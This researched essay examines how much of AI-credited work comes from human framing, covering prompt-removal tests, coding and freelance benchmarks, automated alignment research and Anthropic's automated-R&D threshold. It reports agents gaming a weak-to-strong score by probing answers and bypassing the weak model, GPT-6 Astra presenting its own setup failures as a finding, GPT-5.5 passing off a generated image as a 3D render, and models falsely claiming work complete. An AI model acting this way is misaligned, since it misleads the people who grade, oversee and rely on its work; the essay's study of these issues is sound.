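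The agent eudaemon_0 is harder to classify. Its job was to build a security tool for its owner, and it wrote mostly about security. But it took up an idea from another agent, which worked for a Muslim household and had described how scholars check the chain of people who passed on a saying of the Prophet. Within days eudaemon_0 was recommending similar chains for software that agents share, to record who had written and checked it. The other agent's setup included Sufi traditions, so the idea may have come from that agent's owner. Lewis traces how the vocabulary passed from one agent to the other, but doesn't establish whether eudaemon_0's owner suggested applying it to software. If the owner didn't, eudaemon_0 found a new way to frame a problem it already had, but its goal still came from its owner.

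### Whether companies will sell AI with its own ends

Shipper expected people to keep their position partly for commercial reasons. Customers pay for AI that does what they want, so a company gains little by selling AI that pursues its own goals.

Some buyers choose the more passive product. Kozachek and Srivastava used their test to help their university select an assistant for advising applicants. The university chose Mistral-Small-2603, which produced something in only 3 per cent of its open-ended runs and tended to reply that it needed an instruction when it had no task. The university cared mainly about errors, and nothing this model wrote in the test had contradicted the records.

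But companies are also selling agents that act without waiting for a request. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026 and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) describes them as able to browse the web, send email and make purchases proactively, through accounts the user connects. Large companies had shown interest in such agents earlier in the year. Wilson and colleagues note that OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator in February and Meta bought Moltbook in March.

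These products don't refute Shipper's argument, because an AI can act unasked without having ends of its own. A customer who connects an email account to a Dot wants it to notice an unpaid bill, and the subscription company would pay more for a system that found the failed payments by itself. Customers want AI to take initiative on their behalf. The commercial argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that companies will deliberately build AI with its own ends, but not that they will build AI that sets goals.

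Not everyone wants an obedient AI, and hobbyists can try to make one with its own goals even if nobody sells one. OpenClaw's standard personality file includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Owners can also let an agent rewrite that file. Wilson and colleagues did not let their own agents do this because other people's agents had drifted from their original personalities, and some had become hostile.

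Commercial incentives also affect only what developers try to build, and training can produce goals that nobody intended, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Customers would reject such a system if they recognised the problem, but it is harder to recognise in an agent that makes dozens of unrequested choices a day, most of which its owner never reviews, than in a tool that acts only on instruction.

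## Measuring how much of the framing people supplied

On Moltbook, researchers had to infer from the timing of posts whether a person was directing an agent. A company or laboratory that credits an AI with a piece of work can have better evidence if it keeps the instructions people gave the AI. Those instructions can show whether a person's question already contained the framing, as with the failed payments.

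### A record of what people contributed

A useful record covers six things:

- **Problem:** who chose it, and from what alternatives
- **Scope:** who decided which data, methods or parts of a system to look at
- **Success criterion:** who decided what would count as solving the problem, and whether the AI could see its score
- **Hints about method:** any approach that people suggested or ruled out
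- **Corrections:** each time a person intervened, and what they said
- **Acceptance:** who checked the results, threw out bad ones and chose which to publish

The first three make up the goal and the framing. Hints about method often reveal the framing too, although they seem to be part of execution. For example, telling an analyst to start with the payment logs comes close to telling them what is wrong.

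In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) argue against reducing such a record to a percentage for research in their field, information theory. Hours spent, amount of text and number of proof steps would all give different percentages, and the contributions depend on one another. A person's reformulation may let an AI prove a lemma, a smaller result on the way to a theorem, and the lemma may let the person finish the proof. They prefer to describe who did what for each component. They also keep the origin of an argument separate from its verification, so an AI's lemma still counts as coming from the AI even if researchers check every line.

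People have reasons to keep poor records. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) warns that mathematicians who disclose AI help will be at a disadvantage if their peers think less of theorems proved with AI and can't detect undisclosed help. Companies that sell AI have the opposite incentive, to play down what their staff did. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) recommends that papers include a section on the tools their authors used. This would help more with mathematicians hiding AI's role than with companies playing down their staff's, since a list of tools needn't include what people told the tools to do.

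### Removing inputs one at a time

A record shows what people supplied, but not how much it mattered. Prompt removal measures that by taking out one input, running the AI again and seeing how far the score falls. If S is the score with every input and S₋ᵢ is the score without input i, then

value of input i = S − S₋ᵢ

It resembles Cotra's removal test, but it takes out what people told the AI instead of taking out the people.

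Inputs can duplicate each other. Suppose an AI scores 80 with two hints, 80 with either hint alone and 20 with neither. Removing one hint at a time would make both look useless, although together they add 60 points. The tester therefore has to remove related inputs together as well as one at a time.

Another problem is that prompts mix hints with facts. If the head of retention's instructions mention that the company changed card processors in March, deleting that sentence removes a hint, but it may also remove a fact the analyst would have known from working there. The tester should move the fact into the company's records, where the AI can find it among everything else.

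People should also attempt the task with the shortened prompt. If the analyst does as badly as the AI without the hint, then supplying the hint was part of the head of retention's job, and an AI that needs it could still replace the analyst.

### The Senior Engineer benchmark

Shipper's company, Every, tests coding agents on Proof, a document editor that he built by asking AI for code. Proof kept crashing, partly because several parts of the program could each change what counted as the current document. *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) gives each model a frozen copy of Proof and scores its rewrite out of 100. GPT-5.5 scored 62.5, which Shipper rounds to 62, while rewrites by two senior engineers scored 89 and 96.

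The prompt reads like a complaint from a frustrated owner, but it contains a lot of framing. It describes the crashes, picks out live document collaboration as the part to restructure, and asks for a plan for a "clean first-principles structural rewrite". It also asks which invariants, or rules that must always hold, the new program should obey. The record for GPT-5.5's run looks like this:

| Input | What GPT-5.5 received |
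|---|---|
| Problem | Shipper chose the crashing editor |
| Scope | The prompt singled out live collaboration and set aside the move from the old system to the new one |
| Success criterion | Every wrote the scoring rules, and the prompt asked for invariants, which earn points |
| Hints about method | The prompt suggested starting again, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the plan |
| Corrections | Every twice challenged claims that the work was complete |
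| Acceptance | Every graded the work and reported the best run |

The plan came from another AI, so it doesn't add to the human share, but it does make the score a poor measure of GPT-5.5 alone. According to Every's *Vibe Check* (2026), GPT-5.5 did best when it followed Opus 4.7's plan, but the public part of the review doesn't give a score for GPT-5.5 following its own plan.

Shipper argues in Every that the prompt accounts for much of the result. He predicts that if it asked only to "solve all of the errors that keep popping up", the score would be close to zero, because the model would fix the errors one by one and never consider a rewrite. Every lists no score for such a prompt. The results page mentions one "frame-shift" proposal, but nobody graded it and Every left it off the leaderboard.

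The prediction is plausible, partly because of the scoring rules. They give 25 points for simplifying the program and 17 for leaving no unfinished or competing ways to change a document, and they treat gradual patching as insufficient. A model that stopped every crash with careful patches would therefore score badly, even though it had completed the task in the shorter prompt. A fair test would also measure what Proof's users wanted, such as whether their documents stayed available and free of duplicates over the following month.

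The two engineers would also need the shorter prompt. Shipper assumes that a senior engineer would question the whole design. Many would, but some would fix the errors as requested, and others would ask whether the owner would pay for a rewrite.

Anyone running the test would have to edit the prompt carefully, because it suggests starting again in three places and deleting only one of them would probably change little. Small falls in the score would also mean little, since two AI graders gave the same run by Opus 4.7 scores of 29 and 38, and the leaderboard has only one run per model. Even the published scores aren't directly comparable, because the follow-up instructions differed between models.

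In May, Shipper guessed that models would reach the 80s or 90s within a year. Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5 scored 91, higher than one of the two engineers. It received the same opening prompt, so its score shows that a model can now carry out such a rewrite about as well as a senior engineer. We still don't know whether it would have chosen to rewrite the program.

### An auditor's instructions

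Shipper finds the same pattern in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. He quotes a prompt that gives the AI a spreadsheet of measures a bank uses to track financial crime, and asks it to select rows for an audit. The prompt specifies:

- a 90 per cent confidence level and a 10 per cent tolerable error rate
- which columns to compare and where to put the results
- a threshold of 20 per cent for changes between quarters
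- five business units to include because of past problems
- two measures that carry more risk, and three places and two lines of business to cover
- the names and contents of the tabs in the finished spreadsheets

Someone has already decided what looks suspicious and what the finished work should contain. Most of the remaining work is execution, such as calculating the changes and finding rows that meet the conditions.

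The prompt doesn't say how to calculate the sample size, so the AI still has to judge which formula the auditor needs. One standard formula gives the sample needed to estimate an error rate to within 10 percentage points, which is 1.645² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1², or 68 rows. Another gives the smallest sample that would catch at least one error nine times out of ten if a tenth of all rows were wrong, which is 22 rows, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1.

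A good auditor might also point out a flaw in the instructions. Confidence levels apply to random samples, but the auditor is instructed to pick rows that look risky. That sample may be good for finding errors, but it can't support a claim about all the rows with 90 per cent confidence. An AI that followed the instructions perfectly would miss this flaw, just as the cancellation analyst would miss this kind of problem by perfecting the usual chart.

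A tester could measure the prompt's contribution by deleting the layout of the spreadsheets from it, then the list of business units, then the threshold, until all that remains is a request to check whether the bank's figures are accurate. The past problems at the five units probably aren't in the spreadsheets, so the tester would have to supply earlier audit reports, which a human auditor would also need to pick out those units.

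### Weak models supervising strong ones

Researchers have tried removing some human inputs from a project in AI research. In the experiment that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes, Claude agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

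PGR = (result − weak model's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. The PGR is 0.75 if the weak model scores 60, the best possible score is 80, and a new method reaches 75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed the ideas, designed the experiments and decided what to try next.

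In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the problem, the two models, the data and the measure of success. They also gave the agents working versions of earlier methods, and gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example receives. Anthropic later wrote that setting the direction was the only meaningful role people played. That role was large, because the researchers had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most problems in the field don't have.

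The researchers tested two of these inputs. When they removed the separate starting directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and the PGR fell to a little under 0.69, almost three times the human result. The directions therefore added at least 0.28, but even without them the agents did far better than the two human researchers. Removing a fixed workflow, in which agents had to propose ideas, write a plan and then write code, improved the results. Agents that could choose their own order first ran small experiments to see whether an idea was worth pursuing. The evidence about the workflow is weaker because it comes from trials during development.

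Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a more specific kind of help in a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents trained models to behave better in areas such as deception and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The agents began with an idea from an experienced safety researcher in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well. Giving five agents working together different human ideas didn't help either.

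These results may not conflict with those from April, because the agents in the later study used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and began every run with a survey of earlier research. The directions given in April may also have helped mainly by keeping the agents from pursuing the same ideas, in which case any varied list might have worked. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from runs on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4 per cent. This is weak evidence, with only one run of each kind, but the agents may depend more on what people have already published than on a researcher's advice.

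Neither study removed the choice of problem or the success criterion. Prompt removal may not be able to measure how much they contribute, because without a criterion there is no score to compare. A tester can hide the criterion from the agents and still grade them by it, but someone has still chosen it.

The formula could give a negative value to the researchers' work checking for cheating, because the score might have risen if they had stopped. In April, some agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether their score rose. On mathematics problems, one agent ignored the weak model and told the strong one to choose the most common answer. The researchers disqualified such entries. Reruns therefore need a judge whose answers the agents can't reach, and the final result needs a test on something new.

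April's winning method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. On a production model, it gained only half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they adapted it badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the models and data that people had chosen for them.

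### Two disputed discoveries

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. Their proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. People set the problem, and the prize rules fixed what would count as a solution, so the dispute is about hints about method, the fourth entry in the record.

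The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) report both accounts.

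In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise without an outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). The proof makes it easier to believe that they had a powerful method, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's agents got their own method from that one.

Checking the proof can't settle this either. OpenAI's solution is 166 pages and a certificate that a computer can check. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) considers how the *Annals of Mathematics* would treat it under its policy on computer-assisted proofs. Referees would have to read the pages, and the certificate would have to be open to inspection, but nobody would have to establish who wrote them.

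The agents' original instructions would be better evidence, as would dated records of what OpenAI's staff knew and what data the model had trained on. If the instructions contained a hint, OpenAI could rerun the agents without it, using the same version of the model because a newer one may have learned from the published proof. Success would show that the agents could have found the method unaided, but not that they did so in the original run.

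The other dispute concerns biology. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN, October 2026).

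In The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic says that Claude did not train on users' conversations and that the company's biology team cannot read them. If so, the Copenhagen team's work didn't reach the agents by either route. But Mestre mainly suspected that people had guided the agents, and Anthropic's staff could have done that without seeing the Copenhagen work. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what the staff asked the agents to look for, which results the staff told them to pursue, and who recognised that this result was interesting.

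### Scales of research autonomy

Several groups have proposed scales for grading how independently an AI does research. They use similar numbers for different things. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) covers mathematics and machine learning, and *ZGCM-1* (2026) covers the development of AI systems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) and *AutoResearch AI* (2026) cover science more generally. All four have a level 4:

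| Scale | What happens at level 4 | Next level |
|---|---|---|
| *The Agentic Researcher* | A person brings an idea and outlines a plan, and the AI works on it for hours or days | None |
| *ZGCM-1* | The AI plans and carries out work towards objectives that people set | The AI also identifies the objectives |
| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* | The AI forms smaller questions within a broad area that people choose | The AI identifies important problems itself |
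| *AutoResearch AI* | The AI controls the workflow, does the work and validates the results | None |

So a company could truthfully say its system had reached level 4 whether people had supplied the problem, the plan and regular corrections, or only a field of study. A single level can also hide differences between tasks. *ZGCM-1* rates AI at level 4 for running experiments and deploying models, but at level 2 for designing a model's architecture or its learning algorithm.

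Tian and Narayanan avoid part of this problem by grading each stage separately. For formulating the problem, they use three levels:

- **F-0:** people give the AI a specific problem to solve
- **F-1:** people give it a broad objective or an initial question, and the AI proposes a reformulation or a smaller problem that changes the direction of the research
- **F-2:** people give it only general guidance about the field, and the AI identifies a question and explains why it is new and important

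Tian and Narayanan require substantial evidence for F-2, including evidence of how people framed the work at the start. Proposing a slight variation on somebody's problem doesn't qualify, and neither does explaining afterwards why a problem was important. Other scales cover how the AI found the solution, who verified it and who wrote the explanation.

The grade for formulation depends on where the question came from, not on how hard it was to answer. The Navier–Stokes solution would be F-0, since people had posed the problem long before. April's experiment on weak and strong models would also be F-0, even though the agents had freedom in choosing their methods. If an AI received the usual request for a cancellation report and replaced "why do customers cancel?" with a question about failed payments, it would be at F-1, even though the mathematics is just counting.

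*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) also raises the question of how much knowledge a system starts with. A system that has all of published mathematics must go beyond it to discover anything. At the other extreme, a hypothetical "MathZero" would start from the foundations and try to rediscover the rest. Compared with MathZero, every current model has had enormous human help, but so has every mathematician who went to university. When the record is used to compare an AI with a particular employee, it can leave out what both could have learned beforehand and begin with what people told the AI about the job at hand.

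## Comparing AI output with paid professional work

A record of what people told an AI shows how much of the work the AI did itself, but not whether anyone would pay for the result. To find out, researchers give AI systems projects that professionals have already finished and ask judges to compare the results.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 240 real freelance projects, most of them from the online marketplace Upwork. The test was developed by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Another wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. The freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median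 of 11.5 hours. The average price was $632.60 and the median $200.

The AI receives the brief and the input files, such as photographs or a voice recording. A judge compares its work with the freelancer's and gives one of three ratings:

1. The AI's work doesn't meet the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would turn it down.
2. The AI's work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
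3. The AI's work deserves at least a 2 and is also better overall than the freelancer's.

The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Three people judge each project and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

A typical professional would probably score less than 100 per cent on this scale, because a second freelancer working from the same brief wouldn't match the first every time. The freelancers also chose which past projects to sell to the researchers, and may have chosen work they were proud of.

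Human judging is slow and expensive, so the researchers tried an AI judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how they adjusted it until it gave older models about the same combined score as people did, roughly 3 per cent. It then gave GPT-5.5 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent from human judges, and gave Claude Opus 4.8 more than double the human judges' score. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, though.

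One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why AI output is hard to judge. A client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from the 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to notice this, and AI agents are still bad at operating that kind of software.

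### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

The best automation rate has risen quickly:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

Some reports from July give Fable 5 a score of 16.1 per cent, which corresponds to 35 successes out of 218 projects. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that American export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. The later figure of 15.8 per cent corresponds to 38 out of 240, so the evaluators probably finished the test and found three more successes in the remaining 22 projects.

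The software around the models changed too. At first, agents could spend up to $30 on a project, and the researchers' own setups gave them only an hour and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

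No model on the leaderboard has a score under both the old and new setups, so it isn't possible to say how much of the early rise came from better models. But Opus 4.8 used the same software as Fable 5 in July and scored only 8.3 per cent. Fable 5's larger budget may explain some of that difference, though its higher prices used up much of the extra money.

The November score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41 per cent by about six points in either direction, which is far too little to explain Fable 5.2's lead or the rise since July.

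Most early failures had little to do with how the client framed the task. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 45.6 per cent of failed projects were of amateurish quality and 35.7 per cent were incomplete, for example because a video stopped too soon. Others contained corrupt files, or showed a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The rise in the automation rate is therefore mainly evidence that AI has become much better at execution.

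Longer projects were not harder for the models. In July they still couldn't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down the notes of a recording, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. So METR's estimate that a model can complete software tasks of 16 hours or more doesn't predict which freelance projects it can do.

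### What a success is worth to a client

An automation rate of 41.3 per cent doesn't mean that clients could save 41.3 per cent of their money. Mazeika and colleagues use a separate measure, "autoflation", for the fall in the total cost of the projects if each client uses the cheapest method that works:

autoflation = 1 − (total of the cheapest successful costs ÷ total of the freelancers' prices)

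Suppose freelancers charge $200, $200 and $600 for three projects, and an AI succeeds at one of the $200 projects for $50. The automation rate is 33 per cent, but the total cost falls only from $1,000 to $850, so autoflation is 15 per cent.

This measure treats failed attempts as free. A real client doesn't know in advance which projects the AI will get right, so the client pays for the attempt, checks the result, and hires a freelancer if the AI has failed. If an attempt costs c, a freelancer costs H and the AI succeeds with probability p, the average cost before checking is

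c + (1 − p) × H

If an AI succeeds on 41.3 per cent of $200 projects and each attempt costs $50, a client who tries the AI first and hires a freelancer when it fails will spend an average of $167 per project. This saves $33, minus the cost of checking the AI's work. If each attempt costs $150, the average rises to $267, and the client should hire the freelancer straight away. A client who can tell in advance which projects suit an AI will do better than these averages.

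### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Two other benchmarks cover more ordinary office work. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations, and the company Mercor's APEX-Agents covers three highly paid professions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared them with the Remote Labor Index in February:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
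| Tasks | 240 past freelance projects | 1,320, written by experts | 480, written by experts |
| Type of work | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models | Mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Files | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well |
| Judging | Experts compare AI and human work | Experts compare AI and human work | An AI checks the work against a list of facts |
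| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74 per cent of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval. Judges preferred its work in 60 per cent of comparisons, preferred the professional's in 26 per cent, and called 14 per cent a tie. If two equally good professionals competed and tied as often, each would win 43 per cent of comparisons, and so win or tie 57 per cent. By this measure GPT-5.2 Pro was already better than the professionals in February, and OpenAI and its competitors have released much stronger models since.

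Some of GDPval's tasks have become easier over time. One is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, but a model can now look up what happened. Brand and Burnham estimate that only about 5 per cent of the tasks have this problem, so it can't account for the result.

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 75.5 per cent on APEX-Agents and Opus 5.5 a score of 73.5 per cent. The margins of error are nearly five points, so either model could be better. Mercor has revised the benchmark since its first release, and some of the rise from February's 30 per cent may come from the revision.

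High scores on these tests do not mean that most junior bankers and corporate lawyers are close to redundant. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho notes that models had reached parity with experts on GDPval while AI's effects on the economy remained small. One reason may be that companies can be slow to adopt a technology that works, but the tests also leave out a large part of these jobs.

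### What full marks would leave open

In all three benchmarks, the AI receives one complete instruction, works alone and returns one result. Brand and Burnham point out that people at work usually go back and forth with a client or manager to find out the goal, settle the requirements and get feedback. The tasks are also separate from any company's policies, strategy or other projects. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI could do these professions from end to end. Such scores would show that people could delegate much more of the execution and would spend more of their time planning and checking.

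This simplification distorts freelance projects less than it would a permanent job, because a freelancer often starts with just a brief and some files. But the researchers also made the Remote Labor Index tidier than the freelance market. They left out projects that need conversation with a client, such as tutoring, and projects whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also asked freelancers for missing files and clarifications. In the original project, the freelancer may have had to notice that something was missing and ask for it.

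Turning the cancellation report into a task of this kind would remove the most important part of the work. In the month when the card processor changed, the analyst's report would say that the company was losing customers because their payments failed. A reviewer checking whether the input files were sufficient for that report would notice that the payment logs were missing and add them. The AI would then have both the exit forms and the payment logs, and would hardly need to work out where else to look. Its report might deserve full marks without showing that the AI could have thought to check the payment logs, which is what made the analyst valuable that month.

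AI may be able to do work that the benchmark doesn't test. For example, a one-shot task gives an agent no chance to ask questions, so it can't show whether the agent would have asked a good one.

### Tests with more of the job in them

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) includes some of what these benchmarks leave out by covering a much wider range of work and using judges who have done the job in question. The researchers, at MIT FutureTech, collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI output on over 3,000 tasks that involve text. Workers rated each output from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means the output is just good enough to use without editing, an 8 means it is of average quality, and a 9 means it is superior.

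About 60 per cent of the outputs got at least a 7. The result depends heavily on the standard, as the researchers' fitted curves for a task that takes a person eight hours show:

| Standard | Chance that the output meets it |
|---|---|
| Just good enough, without edits | 56% |
| At least average quality | 45% |
| Superior quality | 24% |

These figures combine more than 40 models, including some very weak ones. The best models' success rate rose from about 50 to 65 per cent between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, on tasks of three to four hours and at the lowest of the three standards. Mertens and colleagues calculate that models would succeed at most text-based tasks 80 to 95 per cent of the time by 2029 if progress continued at this pace. As on the freelance projects, task length made surprisingly little difference to the success rate.

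The study is better evidence of the range of work AI can do than of its ability to do whole jobs. It includes only tasks where GPT-4 estimated that AI would save a worker at least 10 per cent of their time, and the AI still gets one request and gives one answer.

Scale AI's HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) tests agents that need information from people. A fair test must count two kinds of mistake. An agent that never asks may guess wrongly, as a builder might by replacing the pump without asking when the water comes in. An agent that asks about everything leaves the principal to frame the problem. A system would be little help to the head of retention if it found the failed payments only because one of its forty questions was about payments.

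AI agents can also miss problems that nobody has pointed out to them. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on tax work in 50 simulated cases with 1,789 files, incomplete instructions and conflicting records. One client, Anna, had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that she would qualify for a large tax exemption on either date. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, because the exemption requires the owner to have lived in the home for two of the previous five years. Sales often fall through or run late, so a good adviser would have warned her. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that more data could fix, but anyone can check this omission against the tax rules.

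Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, holding them to the standards it applies to employees. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use the same tools as the staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The researchers count this as failure because they would have sent the work back if a colleague had submitted it.

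In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The cancellation analyst could make the same mistake by treating "no reason given" as a fact about customers, when it reflects how the company closes accounts. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard for an employee.

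The widest of these tests simulates entire nine-hour workdays, in which an agent must handle changing responsibilities and follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 per cent. Comparing Fable 5.2 with an employee requires knowing how many of the same days an employee would complete.

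### Returning a benchmark to zero

Shipper argues that when models do well on any benchmark, testers can bring scores back to zero by leaving more of the problem for the models to define. For example, he predicts that a model asked only to fix the errors in the crashing document editor would score close to zero.

The February scores are weak evidence for Shipper's claim. Models that matched professionals on GDPval succeeded at only 4 per cent of freelance projects, but the freelance briefs were just as complete as GDPval's. The models failed mostly in execution, because they were bad at making videos and 3D models. A fair test has to keep the type of work the same and give the models less complete briefs.

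In a small example from Epoch AI, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their benchmark because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Replacing mastered tasks is a sensible way to keep a test informative, but it makes the average score misleading over time. Suppose an office tests an AI on ten tasks and replaces each one with something harder as soon as the AI masters it. The score could stay at 65 per cent for years while the AI took over everything on the original list. Testers who replace tasks should therefore also report how the AI does on the old version.

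ORGWorld is evidence against the strongest form of the claim. Agents in it manage a whole day, a much broader task than a single brief. Although 13 models did badly, the best model completed more than two-thirds of the days. The other tests in this group are harder, since no model has yet met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. The best scores on Epoch AI's test are still well above zero, although a partly finished task earns credit there and would earn none on the Remote Labor Index.

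The frame should extend only as far as the employee's job. Shipper can reply that a tester could always widen it again, but the same is true when testing people. An examiner can set a paper that any student will fail, and failing it doesn't show that the student has learned nothing.

Within that limit, a company could test the claim. Before a new model comes out, it could use prompt removal to make increasingly wide versions of the same piece of work and have its employees attempt all of them. If Shipper is right, a model that matches the employees on the narrow version will fall well behind them on the wider ones. If the model keeps up on every version, widening the frame no longer gives the employees an advantage in that job.

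Ho expects something in between. As AI takes over one part of a job, people find that another part was limiting them. If an AI could prepare better questions for Epoch AI's podcast than the staff can, the staff would still have to come up with good follow-ups during the recording. Ho thinks this can go on for surprisingly long, and that forecasts based on a single task will put automation too early, but that "the last bottlenecks will eventually fall".

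How long each bottleneck lasts matters as much as whether another one follows. The best score on the freelance projects rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months. If a wider test takes a year to write and models master it in six months, its authors can still say that a wider test is always possible, but employees will get little protection from that. A tester who keeps widening the test will also eventually ask whether the company should sell subscriptions at all, which is outside the cancellation analyst's job.

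## Judging whether AI can replace AI researchers

People have studied the automation of AI research more closely than that of any other knowledge job. AI companies keep detailed records of the work, and they have a strong reason to study its automation, because a model that could do the research could help build a better model. New models might then arrive faster than people can check whether they are safe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, therefore includes a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic changed its test for that threshold considerably during 2026.

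### A survey of 16 employees

Under the original test, a model had to be able to replace an entry-level researcher, a grade Anthropic calls L4. The model could first have up to three months of modest improvements to its tools and the software around it.

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Models were already close to the top score on most of its autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer show that a model fell short. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

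METR's objections came out in May. The fullest list is in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which rates each objection by severity. One of the more serious is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero. If all 16 employees had put it at 45 per cent, Anthropic would have got the same unanimous result.

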